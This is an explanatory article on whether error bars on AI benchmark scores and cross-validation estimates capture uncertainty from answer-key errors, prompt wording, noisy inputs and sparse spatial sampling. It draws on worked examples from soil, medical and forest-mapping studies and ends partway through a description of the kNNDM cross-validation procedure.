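# Do error bars on AI benchmark scores include uncertainty in the input data?

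## What does an error bar on a test score measure, and what is input-data uncertainty?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use it to measure what an AI system can do. The overall score is usually the share of items the system gets right. Some developers report an error bar with the score, such as "80%, plus or minus 4 points", to show how far chance could have moved it. Error bars come from statistics and are also used in opinion polls and drug trials.

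Statisticians tested models on fresh cases long before language models existed. Suppose a soil scientist fits a model that predicts the carbon content of soil from rainfall and slope. The cases used for fitting make a poor test because the model has already adapted to their quirks, so scientists usually measure error on held-out data, which are cases kept out of the fitting and used only for testing. When cases are too scarce to set many aside, cross-validation uses every case for both fitting and testing. The scientist splits the data into, say, ten parts, fits the model on nine, measures its error on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been used as the test. The cross-validation estimate is the average of these errors. A benchmark is in effect a held-out test (provided that its items have not leaked into the model's training data), and the simplest error bar for it uses the same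 arithmetic.

### The interval for 400 items

Suppose a model answers 400 items and gets 320 right, a score of 80%. Another 400 items of the same kind would have given a slightly different score, perhaps 78% or 83%. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, over repetitions of the sampling. For items that are simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

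$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} = 0.02,$$

where *s* is the score and *n* the number of items. The standard error is therefore 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, here from about 76% to 84%. Since *n* sits under a square root, an interval half as wide takes four times as many items.

The 95% describes the method used to calculate the interval. If every assumption behind the calculation were correct, 95% of the intervals from very many studies would contain the true value. The share that really do contain it is called the coverage. If the coverage of a "95%" interval is really 70%, the interval is too narrow for its label. People often misread the 95% as the probability that the true value lies between 76 and 84. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland,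 Senn and colleagues, 2016) points out that any one interval either contains the true value or does not. The 95% is also not the chance that the next score will fall inside the interval, which is only 83% for a second study of the same size, even under ideal conditions.

Miller asks the reader to imagine an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions from which someone drew the 400 at random. Repeating the study then means drawing 400 new questions for the same model. The formula also captures any variation in the model's answers from run to run. Everything else stays the same: the wording of the prompt, the answer key, the software around the model, and the judge, which is the person or model that scores answers no automatic check can handle. None of these adds anything to the 2-point standard error. If the evaluator had worded the instructions differently and got 75%, the same formula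 would have produced an interval from about 71 to 79. A reader who saw only one of the two intervals would not know that different wording could produce the other.

### What the score is supposed to estimate

Whether that omission is a mistake depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An estimand is the exact quantity that a study aims to estimate. *Reorganizing Graduate Statistical Inference for Modern Biostatistical Practice* (2026) recommends that students first ask which quantity would answer the scientific question if they knew the whole population, and only then estimate it from a sample. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) states that a "dataset does not determine its own estimand".

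Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, brought the idea of an estimand into AI evaluation from guidelines for clinical trials. Their estimand has four parts: the population the claim is about, how evaluators obtain their data and handle its defects, the measure applied to each case, and the rule for combining the cases into one number. "320 right out of 400" specifies the measure and the rule but leaves open the population and the handling of the data, both of which affect the width of a correct interval.

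Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt and gets 80% of 400 test items right. Its accuracy on those items with that prompt is exactly 80%, so no error bar is needed. Its accuracy on all similar items with that prompt is uncertain, with a standard error of 2 points and a 95% interval from 76% to 84%. If the evaluator wants the accuracy averaged over all reasonable wordings of the prompt, but has tried only one, picked more or less at random, the standard error is larger. If rewording moves the accuracy with a standard deviation of, say, 3 points, independently of the variation between items, the standard error becomes √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 points.

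| Estimand | What a repetition would change | Standard error | Correct 95% interval | Coverage of the interval 76–84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these items, this prompt | Nothing | 0 | Exactly 80 | 100% |
| Accuracy on all similar items, this prompt | Items | 2.0 points | 76–84 | 95% |
| Accuracy on all similar items, all reasonable prompts | Items and prompt | 3.6 points | 73–87 | 72% |

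A bigger benchmark makes coverage worse in the last case. With 10,000 items, the item-based standard error falls to 0.4 points and the printed interval shrinks to 79.2–80.8, but the 3 points from wording remain, so the interval covers the prompt-averaged accuracy only about 20% of the time. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also found in simulations that variance from the choice of prompt and judge does not shrink as items are added, so an interval that ignores it misses the true value more often as the test grows.

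*New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the quantities in the first two rows benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The simple interval is valid for generalized accuracy and wider than it needs to be for benchmark accuracy. The difference matters in practice because published intervals follow both conventions, or something in between, under the same "95%" label. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics testing platform MathArena, judges its intervals against hypothetical reruns of the same model on the same benchmark, with four answers per question, so the items never change. The intervals in *Beyond BLEU* (2026), a study of benchmarks for sign language translation, show how far a score would move on another sample of sentences while the bank of test questions stays the same. Both choices are legitimate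 and openly stated, but readers make a mistake if they use an interval built for one estimand to judge another.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, rather than the error of the particular model fitted to the data. The usual standard error is also too small, because each case is used for both fitting and testing, which makes the errors in different parts of the data correlated. In one simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 predictors, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The inputs in that simulation were exact, so any problems caused by bad data would be additional.

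### Three forms of input-data uncertainty

Input-data uncertainty arises because the data given to a model or an evaluation contain measurement errors or could reasonably have been different.

The most familiar form of input-data uncertainty is mismeasured inputs to a fitted model. The soil model needs a rainfall figure for every point on the map, but gauge readings contain errors, and most points have no gauge. This differs from having the wrong model. *Constraint Hypergraphs as a Unifying Framework for Digital Twins* (2025), a paper on computer models that mirror a physical system, gives the example of a diesel generator's fuel tank. Not knowing whether the tank is full or empty is data uncertainty, while the assumption that a tank can only be full or empty is a source of model uncertainty.

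The reference answers that a test compares with the model's output can also contain errors. For the soil model these answers are laboratory measurements of carbon, and for a benchmark they are the answer key. *How is model-related uncertainty quantified and reported in different disciplines?* (2022) likewise counts the response, the quantity a model predicts, as a source of uncertainty within the data, separate from the model's parameters and structure. Binette and Reiter describe an example from their own field, the evaluation of a system that groups patents by inventor. Annotators worked out the true groups for a sample, and to save labour they could start from the system's predictions and correct them. They tended to leave a prediction alone unless it was clearly wrong. The resulting score measured the system's agreement with a lightly corrected copy of its own output, and Binette and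 Reiter argue that the evaluation should have declared this as its estimand from the start.

The remaining form, which is specific to AI evaluation, comes from arbitrary choices of prompt and setup. An evaluator must choose one wording among many that mean the same thing. They must also choose an elicitation setup, which is everything around the model that affects the abilities it shows, such as its tools, its number of attempts and how much text it may generate.

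Calling this input-data uncertainty extends the statistical term and needs defending, because a prompt has no true value to get wrong, as a rainfall measurement does. "Answer with a single letter" is no more correct than "Choose A, B, C or D", and the evaluator knows exactly which one the model received. Still, the prompt is part of the data that go into the model, and if an equally acceptable prompt would have given a different score, the reader of that score is in much the same position as the reader of a map based on one doubtful set of rain gauges. Greenland and colleagues say that a statistical model should represent both the data at hand and the alternative data that "might have been observed", and that analysts' many choices often make it unclear what those alternatives are. There is also a precedent in energy research. *Detail or uncertainty?* (2022) acknowledges that modellers do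 not usually call their own modelling choices "input parameters", but it treats one such choice as another uncertain input, with each option equally likely, to compare its effect with those of the ordinary inputs.

The extension works only where the choice is arbitrary. A company that wants to know how its product performs with the exact prompt it will ship has no uncertainty of this kind, because that prompt is part of what it wants to measure. Messing makes a similar distinction, treating items and prompts as random draws from those an evaluator might have used, but the judge model and the sampling temperature (which controls how random a model's output is) as fixed, since evaluators usually pick these on purpose. The extension suits setups less well than prompts, because a better scaffold (the software that lets a model act in steps and use tools) is not really a random variation on a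 worse one.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

All three forms can produce both random and systematic error, but more data reduces only the random error. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard terms of measurement, defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement. Its average is generally assumed to be zero, so the mean of 100 independent readings has a tenth of the random error of a single reading. JCGM defines systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably. A rain gauge that reads 5% low will still read 5% low, on average, after 100 readings.

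Wrong reference answers can bias a score, and adding items with the same rate of mistakes narrows the interval without removing the bias. Suppose the key to the 400-item benchmark is wrong on 20 items, and the model answered 16 of those correctly but lost the point each time. With a corrected key it would have scored 336 out of 400, or 84% instead of 80%, which is at the very top of the interval from 76% to 84%. On a benchmark of 10,000 items with the same rate of mistakes, the interval would run from 79.2% to 80.8%, and the accuracy under a correct key, still 84%, would fall outside it.

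Whether an error counts as random or systematic depends on what one repeats. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, write the score on item *i* as

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i.$$

Here θ is the model's true accuracy on the item, ε is random error, and *s* is the combined effect of the phrasing *x*, settings *h* such as temperature, and context *c*, such as the standing instructions that precede a question. If an evaluator runs the same prompt a thousand times, ε averages out and *s* remains. If the evaluator instead runs many different phrasings of each item, *s* averages out too, assuming, as Jo and Wilson do, that its mean over all natural phrasings is zero. Language models that judge other models' answers behave similarly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates the variation in a judge's verdicts between trials from biases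 such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. Averaging repeated verdicts from the same judge reduces the variation but can leave the bias in place.

An error bar computed from the scatter between items can reflect only what varied from item to item. This leaves open whether error bars from held-out tests and cross-validation capture input-data uncertainty, since the held-out cases may have the same faults as the rest of the data. It also leaves open whether published intervals for AI capability understate uncertainty in the same way, because they rest on one answer key, one prompt and one setup.

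## Do cross-validation and held-out tests capture errors in the input data?

Cross-validation and held-out tests capture some errors in the input data. If each input has its own random error, and these errors are as large in the held-out data as they will be when people use the model, the held-out error already includes their effect. But a held-out test does not reveal an error that the training and held-out data share, or account for noise that will be larger or smaller in use. It also does not correct the bias that noisy inputs cause in a model's coefficients, and a model with the wrong slope can still have a correctly measured prediction error.

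### A worked example with noisy rain gauges

In a simpler version of the soil model, rainfall is the only predictor of carbon content. True rainfall, *X*, is in standardised units, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Carbon content is *Y* = *X* + *e*, so the true slope is 1. The residual *e* is the part of carbon content unrelated to rainfall, and it has a variance of 0.25. The scientist has only gauge readings, *W* = *X* + *U*, where the noise *U* has a variance of 0.5 and is independent of *X* and *e*.

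A straight line fitted to the readings will not have a slope of 1, however many sites the scientist visits. Its slope tends to

$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(U)} = \frac{1}{1+0.5} = 0.67.$$

A very high reading usually reflects both real rain and upward noise, and only the real rain goes with extra carbon. The noise therefore pulls the estimated slope between rain and carbon towards zero, an effect statisticians call attenuation. Attenuation grows with the variance of the noise (*Scalar-on-function regression with measurement error in the functional regressors*, 2026).

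The prediction error at a new site is *Y* − *bW* = (1 − *b*)*X* − *bU* + *e*. Its average square, the mean squared error, is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 \times 1 + \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \times 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.583.$$

The error at held-out sites is also 0.583 on average, because their gauges are equally noisy. This is the right figure for anyone predicting carbon with such gauges. With perfect gauges the error would be 0.25, so input noise contributes more than half of the 0.583, and the held-out test captures that whole contribution.

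The biased slope of 0.67 is the best one for this prediction task. Replacing it with the true slope of 1 would raise the prediction error to 0.75, because the larger slope also magnifies the noise. But if the scientist wants to know how much carbon goes with an extra unit of rain, 0.67 is a third too low, and she can't tell that from the held-out error.

As with the faulty answer key, more data narrows the interval but doesn't remove the bias. With 100 sites, the usual 95% interval for the slope runs from about 0.54 to 0.79. With 10,000 sites, it runs from 0.65 to 0.68. Both exclude the true value of 1, but the second looks more authoritative. *Exposure variables in veterinary epidemiology* warns that work with very large datasets can produce "a very precise, but biased estimate". *Examining the robustness of observational associations to model, measurement and sampling uncertainty* found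 that noise in the variable of interest usually shrinks its estimated effect, but that when the variables the analyst adjusts for are also noisy, the error can go in either direction, so a reader can't assume that the true effect is larger than the published one.

### When the held-out error is wrong

Held-out error matches error in use only if the two sets of data have the same faults. In the table, one condition changes at a time while the fitted slope is held at 0.67.

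| Condition | Held-out error | Error in use |
|---|---|---|
| Same gauge noise everywhere | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| Noise variance doubles in use | 0.583 | 0.806 |
| Gauges are exact in use | 0.583 | 0.361 |
| Gauges read 0.5 too high in training and held-out data, but not in use | 0.583 | 0.694 |
| Laboratory records carbon 0.5 too high in training and held-out data | 0.583 | 0.833 |

The held-out error is the same in every row, so the scientist could not use it to tell which row applies. A gauge offset does not harm prediction if it persists in use, because the fitted line compensates for it. But if the laboratory values are offset, the model learns to predict the inflated values. It does this well on the held-out data, yet its predictions are still 0.5 too high. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can cause the same problem if a model has learned them from its training data.

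Random errors in the held-out carbon values have the opposite effect, making the predictions look less accurate than they are. If these errors have a variance of 0.1, the measured error rises from 0.583 to 0.683, although the predictions are no further from the true carbon content.

Training and test data can share the same error, as in a study of clay under buildings. Wang, Bai and Li (2026), in *A BOHB-optimized stacking ensemble approach for predicting the coefficient of compressibility*, used 454 laboratory tests of clay from Guilin, China, to predict how much the clay compresses under load. Their model explains about 97% of the variation in the test data. They also note that conventional laboratory tests disturb the soil samples, so laboratory values differ systematically from values in the ground. The 97% therefore measures agreement with laboratory values. An engineer predicting how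 far a building will sink also needs to allow for the difference between laboratory and ground, which can't be estimated by splitting the 454 tests because they were all done in the laboratory.

In medicine, measurements often change between the study and the clinic. For example, researchers may average several blood pressure readings taken under standard conditions, while a busy clinic may not follow that protocol. In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated how such changes affect models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. They fitted each model to 2,000 patients and tested it on 2,000 new ones, whose measurements had the same, more or less random noise. They used the c-statistic to measure how well the model ranked patients. This is the chance that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than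 a random patient without it. They also computed the calibration slope, which is 1 when the predicted risks are spread out by the right amount and below 1 when they are too extreme.

When the noise was the same in both groups, the c-statistic stayed at 0.70 and the calibration slope at 1. When the new patients' measurements were noisier, the average c-statistic fell from 0.75 to 0.66 and the calibration slope was 0.38. When their measurements were less noisy, the c-statistic rose from 0.66 to 0.75, but the calibration slope was 3.1, meaning the predicted risks were much too close to the average. So even better data can make a model's predicted probabilities wrong. A constant offset in the new measurements made the predicted risks too high overall but left the c-statistic unchanged, so a test that reports only how well the model ranks patients would miss the error.

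The passage of time can cause a similar mismatch. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) compared ordinary cross-validation, which mixes early and late cases, with tests that always predict later cases from earlier ones. On 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, ordinary cross-validation gave scores that were 0.023 higher on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. On 92 datasets of currency prices, where Roth expected no exploitable pattern over time, the difference was close to zero. Held-out cases may also come from different places than those where people will use the model, which matters a lot for maps.

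### Why the spread across folds is a poor standard error

Cross-validation has another fault, in the error bar around its estimated error, which would remain even if every input were exact. Many researchers calculate this error bar by dividing the standard deviation of the error across the folds (the parts into which they split the data) by the square root of the number of folds. That formula ignores the correlation between folds mentioned earlier. With ten folds, any two of the ten fitted models share eight-ninths of their training cases, so if a few odd cases distort the model, they do so in most folds at once. An increase in error common to all the folds doesn't add to the spread between them, so the formula misses it.

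Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out what the formula leaves out. For *n* cases in folds of size *m*, the variance of the cross-validation estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma,$$

where σ² is the variance of the error on a single case, ω is the covariance between two errors in the same fold, and γ is the covariance between two errors in different folds. The usual formula in effect keeps only the first term. Even tiny covariances matter, because there are so many pairs of cases. Take 100 cases in ten folds, with σ² = 1 and both covariances equal to 0.02. The first term is 0.01, but the whole sum is 0.03, so the true variance is three times the usual estimate. A nominal 95% interval would then have a coverage of about 74%.

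Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula can recover the missing terms from the same errors without bias for every possible distribution of the data. An unbiased estimate of a variance has to come from products of pairs of errors. The average value of each product is a variance or covariance plus the square of the mean error, μ². To get the variance right, the total weights on the three types of product must be 1/*n*, (*m* − 1)/*n* and (*n* − *m*)/*n*, which add up to 1. To cancel μ², the same weights must add up to 0, so no choice of weights can do both. One run of cross-validation yields only one average, so if all the errors are high together, we cannot tell from that run whether the cause is bad luck or a high mean error. Splitting the same data again at random does not help because, as Bengio and Grandvalet explain, the new splits are not independent repetitions.

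The theorem doesn't imply that the bias is always large. In the paper's simulations with well-behaved data, the covariance between folds mattered mainly in small samples. When the data had outliers, it contributed about as much as σ², even with 20 cases per model parameter.

The result from Bates and colleagues on average error over training sets also affects what the interval can be expected to contain. They show that in ordinary linear regression with normally distributed residuals, once the inputs are fixed, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. A scientist could learn just as much about this model's error by cross-validating a different dataset with the same inputs and freshly drawn outcomes.

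Their remedy for the narrow intervals, nested cross-validation, measures how far cross-validation's error estimate tends to be from the true error. The analyst sets one fold aside, runs ordinary cross-validation on the remaining folds, then fits the model to all of those folds and tests it on the one set aside. The squared difference between the two error figures includes both the error of cross-validation and the noise from testing on a single small fold. The analyst estimates that noise from the spread of errors within the fold and subtracts it. Averaging the result over every fold and many random splits gives an estimate of the mean squared error of cross-validation, which sets the width of the interval.

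In a simulation with 200 cases and 1,000 predictors, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 21% of the time with ordinary cross-validation and 8% with nested cross-validation. The nested intervals were about 1.7 times as wide. In the 90-case simulation described earlier, they still missed 13% of the time. With the ten folds and 200 random splits used in these experiments, nested cross-validation can require 20,000 model fits instead of ten. Because every fold comes from the same dataset, it is no better than ordinary cross-validation at detecting a badly calibrated gauge.

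### How far off the intervals are in practice

This matters in brain imaging because scans are expensive and samples are small. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, counted 642 studies with a median of 89 cases per study. Earlier experiments on real brain scans had compared cross-validated accuracy with accuracy on a large separate part of the data. The 5th percentile of the difference was at least 10 points below zero, and the 95th was at least 10 points above. A model with a reported accuracy of 75% could therefore easily have a real accuracy of 65%.

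To find out how much of this came from sample size alone, Varoquaux simulated two groups of cases that a simple classifier could tell apart 75% of the time, and checked each cross-validated accuracy against the accuracy on 10,000 new cases. The table gives the error bars a researcher would have calculated from the folds and the actual errors, both as 90% ranges in percentage points. "Leave-one-out" makes each case its own fold. The other method sets aside a random 20% of the cases and repeats this 50 times.

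| Cases | Leave-one-out: calculated | Leave-one-out: real | 50 random splits: calculated | 50 random splits: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 | ±18.9 | ±3.4 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 |

Random splits give slightly more accurate estimates but much worse error bars. With fifty splits, the formula divides by the square root of 50 as if each split were an independent measurement, but the splits reuse the same cases. Larger samples reduce the real errors, but even at 1,000 cases the error bar from random splits is less than a third as wide as it should be.

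In *Validating the Validation*, Robinson, Glen and Lee (2019) adapted this simulation while re-examining a large comparison of models that predict the biological activity of chemical compounds. In artificial data with 300 training cases and three folds, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 79.7% of the time, even though they extended 4.3 standard errors to either side to allow for the small number of folds. In the real compound data, one test fold held two active compounds and one inactive one, so its ranking score could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The original comparison still gave it the same weight as a fold of 36 compounds.

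The largest check on real data is Roth's, which used about 1,800 datasets. Roth withheld half of each dataset, ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half, and counted how often the nominal 95% interval contained the score from the withheld half. The interval contained it 55% of the time with the usual formula, and 70% with a multiplier that allows for having only five folds. These figures probably exaggerate the fault, because the withheld half is no larger than the half used for cross-validation, so its score is uncertain too. Even a correct 95% interval would contain that score only about 83% of the time, as with any second study of the same size, but this is still well above 55% and 70%. The best of the six methods Roth compared, which was also the crudest, used the standard deviation across folds without dividing it by anything, and reached 87%. There is no settled replacement for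 the usual formula. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) compares 13 methods and notes that proofs of their validity are sparse.

The usual formula works in some conditions. In one of Bates and colleagues' simulations, an ordinary regression with 20 predictors, the simple intervals worked well once there were about 400 cases. Dependence between folds does not arise when a fixed model is scored on a single held-out test, because no test case has helped to train the model and, if the cases are drawn independently, their errors are independent. AI benchmarks are normally tests of this sort, so their error bars avoid this problem, but they are still affected by errors in input data such as rain-gauge readings and laboratory values.

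### What can be done about noisy inputs

The most direct remedy is to repeat the measurements. If the scientist averages two independent readings at each site, the noise variance falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the fitted slope rises to 0.8 and the prediction error drops to 0.45. With four readings, the slope is 0.89 and the error is 0.361. The scientist can also use repeated readings to estimate the noise variance of a single reading, which is half the variance of the difference between two, but cannot use them to detect a constant offset.

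However, more precise measurements in the study can make the model's predictions worse in use if users do not measure as precisely. Suppose the scientist trains and tests the model on averages of four readings, but users give it single readings. The held-out error is 0.361, but the error in use is 0.657. A model trained on single readings would have had an error of 0.583 in use.

Analysts can also propagate the noise by simulation, drawing many plausible versions of the inputs, running the model on each and looking at the spread of the predictions. Wang and colleagues did this for their clay model, and for 80% of the samples the resulting 90% interval was less than 0.05 units wide, where compressibility ranged from 0.17 to 0.70. Such an interval doesn't capture the total uncertainty. The model's ordinary test error already implies a 90% interval about 0.06 wide, if the errors are roughly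 normal. In the rainfall example, propagating the gauge noise through the fitted line accounts for 0.222 of the total error of 0.583. It leaves out the residual variation in carbon and the error from the flattened slope, so a nominal 95% interval built from it would contain the true carbon content only 77% of the time.

Neither the held-out test nor the propagation of noise corrects the slope. For that, statisticians can use simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, which Cook and Stefanski introduced in 1994. The idea is to make the data worse on purpose, observe how the estimate deteriorates, and then reason backwards to data with no noise at all. *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (2026) sets out the steps, which look like this for the rainfall example:

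1. Choose several amounts of extra noise, as multiples *s* of the original noise variance: say 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.
2. For each *s*, add simulated noise to the readings, so that the total noise variance becomes 0.5(1 + *s*), and refit the line. Do this many times and average the slopes. They come to 0.67, 0.57, 0.50, 0.44 and 0.40.
3. Fit a curve to these slopes as a function of *s*.
4. Follow the curve back to *s* = −1, where the total noise variance would be zero, and read off the slope.

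The curve is the weak point, because the analyst has no data between *s* = −1 and *s* = 0. In this example the correct curve is 1/(1.5 + 0.5*s*), which gives exactly 1 at *s* = −1. A quadratic curve, a common choice, fits the five slopes closely but gives 0.90, which is wrong but much closer than the uncorrected 0.67. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) notes that statisticians know the right form of the curve for simple linear regression but not for most other settings. Its own application is a study of weight gain in pregnancy with up to 18 noisy inputs and a noisy outcome, for which no SIMEX software was readily available.

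SIMEX also needs the size of the original noise. If the scientist assumed that the gauge noise had a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.5, even the correct type of curve would give a slope of 0.8. Assuming 0.75 would give 1.33. *Generalized functional linear regression models* (2023) therefore estimates the noise variance from repeat measurements, and cautions that the method also depends on the right assumption about the noise's distribution. When there are no repeat measurements, *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* suggests running the correction with assumed variances, taken from the literature or from experts. The scientist would then report that the slope lies between 0.8 and 1.33, depending on how noisy the gauges are. This range is far wider than the 0.65 to 0.68 from 10,000 sites, but it contains the true slope.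 The same procedure can be used in any analysis with a noisy input measurement, including estimates of AI capability that depend on how long tasks take people.

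## Is the uncertainty largest where validation data are sparse?

A model's error is always harder to estimate where validation data are sparse, but it may be no larger there. It is larger only if the sparsely sampled places differ from the well-sampled ones or the model's inputs are worse there. This question has been studied longest in environmental mapping, where a map of soil or forest gives a value for every square kilometre, but the field measurements behind it usually come from a few much-studied areas.

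### Two regions with unequal data

Suppose the soil scientist's map covers two regions of equal area and she has 100 validation points. Errors at individual points have a standard deviation of 1 in both regions.

| Region | Share of map | Validation points | Average error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90 | 1 | 0.11 |
| B | 50% | 10 | 3 | 0.32 |

The average held-out error is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, but the average error over the map is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.0. They differ because the held-out average weights each region by its number of points rather than its area. The average score on an AI benchmark with many short tasks and few long ones is similarly weighted toward the short tasks.

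The standard error for region B is three times that for region A, because B has a ninth as many points. The usual error bar around 1.2 shows neither problem. It is a 95% interval calculated from the scatter of all 100 errors, and it runs from 0.97 to 1.43, well below 2.0.

The scientist can correct the average by giving each point in B nine times the weight of a point in A. The estimate becomes 2.0, with an interval from 1.67 to 2.33, and nine-tenths of the remaining variance comes from B. This correction would be impossible if B had no points.

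### Random and spatial cross-validation

Sampling points on real maps tend to cluster, though rarely into two neat regions. Nearby places also tend to be alike, which geographers call spatial autocorrelation. If the scientist assigns clustered points to folds at random, almost every held-out point has a near neighbour in the training data, so the test is easy. In spatial cross-validation, she holds out whole blocks of the map at a time, so the model has to predict places further from its training data.

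The choice can completely change the assessment of a map, as Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) showed for central African forests in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. Two widely used maps of tropical forest biomass had good validation statistics but showed opposite regional patterns there. To find out why, Ploton and colleagues combined inventories of 11.8 million trees in five countries into about 60,000 one-kilometre squares. They then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict biomass from 36 satellite, climate and terrain variables.

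With ten random folds, the model explained 53% of the variation in biomass (an R² of 0.53), with a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare. With 44 spatial clusters as folds, R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5, only slightly below the error of 82 from predicting the average biomass everywhere.

Ploton and colleagues also tested 1,000 squares one at a time, removing all training squares within a chosen radius of the test square. R² was 0.50 with no squares removed, about 0.15 at 50 km and close to zero beyond 100 km. A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well as the full model. The researchers could also locate a square to within about 25 km using only the satellite and environmental variables. The variables were indicating roughly where each square was, and the predictions came mostly from the biomass of neighbouring squares.

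Large gaps between the two kinds of test are common. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites two global maps with a similar pattern, one of nematodes (soil worms) and one of leaf area relative to leaf weight. *Ensemble machine learning method for δ18O prediction in groundwater* (Mohamed, Sadek and Kandil, 2026) reports another large gap in a study that used 100 groundwater samples from Egypt to predict the balance of oxygen isotopes, which indicates where the water came from.

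| Quantity mapped | R², random test | R², spatial test |
|---|---|---|
| Forest biomass, central Africa | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Nematode abundance, world | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Specific leaf area, world | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Oxygen isotopes in groundwater, Egypt | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The Egyptian figures exclude four samples with unusual chemistry. When Mohamed and colleagues included them, R² fell from 0.83 to 0.82 on the random test and from 0.50 to 0.32 on the spatial test. They took this as a reason to leave the four out. It could equally mean that the model would predict poorly in unsampled parts of the aquifer, which may contain more water of that kind.

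The gap is sometimes smaller. *Spatial Distribution of Carbon Stored in Forests*, a study of the Democratic Republic of Congo based on airborne laser measurements, found a typical error of 61 tonnes per hectare when it held out individual plots and 70 when it held out bands of latitude.

### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

None of this proves that the spatial figure is the right one for the map. Supporters of spatial cross-validation, including Ploton and colleagues, argue that test data must be independent of training data. Biomass in central Africa is autocorrelated over more than 100 km, and they consider a test square within that distance of the training data to be closer to a copy of those data than to a new observation.

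Wadoux and colleagues replied in 2021 with *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. If sampling points cover a map evenly, most places on the map have a measured neighbour close by. Spatial cross-validation removes those neighbours, so it tests the model on a harder task than making the map. In their simulation of forest biomass in the Amazon, it severely overestimated the error when the points were placed randomly or almost randomly. But as Linnenbrink and colleagues point out, the same simulation confirmed the other side's main complaint, that random cross-validation makes maps from clustered points look much too accurate.

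Wadoux and colleagues prefer a probability sample, in which new test locations are chosen at random and every place on the map has a known chance of selection. In the two-region example, about 50 of 100 such locations would fall in each region, and the estimated map error would be 2.0, with a standard error of 0.14. Autocorrelation does not bias this estimate, because the randomness comes from the choice of locations and does not depend on an assumption about how errors vary across the map.

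Both sides accept that probability sampling is the best method, but hardly anyone can afford it for a large map. *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2022) discusses several prominent global maps, none of which is based on a probability sample. Most of the mapmakers merged existing data, which came largely from Europe and North America.

In a simulation, de Bruin, Brus, Wadoux and colleagues showed how much the arrangement of sample points affects cross-validated estimates of map error (*Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*, 2022). They treated existing maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe as the truth and drew 100 samples of about 5,000 points under each of five sampling designs. They then trained a random forest on each sample and compared its cross-validated error with its actual error over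 the whole map.

When the points were random or evenly spaced, random cross-validation came within 10% of the true error in nearly all samples, while cross-validation with spatial blocks overestimated it every time. For moderately clustered points, two methods that allow for differences in sampling density worked best. The simpler one weights each squared error by the inverse of the local density of points, which is the same correction as counting each point in region B nine times.

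Weighted estimates were still clearly too optimistic in a design where 90% of the points fell in ten of 100 districts. Another design copied the layout of the African biomass data, which left large areas without any points. In that design, every method except spatial blocks was strongly optimistic, and even the blocks slightly underestimated the error for biomass. An analyst also cannot tell how large the blocks should be to make prediction as hard as it is in a real gap. And because the errors in different folds are correlated, none of these estimates has a reliable interval.

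The "true" maps in this simulation were smooth model output, so real maps are probably less accurate than the simulated ones. De Bruin and colleagues saw no reason for the direction of the biases to change.

### Matching the test to the map

A newer approach gives up the aim of independence. If a typical place on the map is 40 km from the nearest sampling point, then a typical held-out point should also be about 40 km from the nearest training point. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, turned this idea into a procedure called k-fold nearest-neighbour distance matching:

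1. Measure the distance from each prediction location on the map to the nearest sampling point.
2. Test whether the sampling points lie closer to each other than the map locations lie to them. If not, use random folds.
3. Otherwise, group the points into clusters in up to 100 ways, from a few large clusters to many small ones, and merge the clusters into the desired number of folds.
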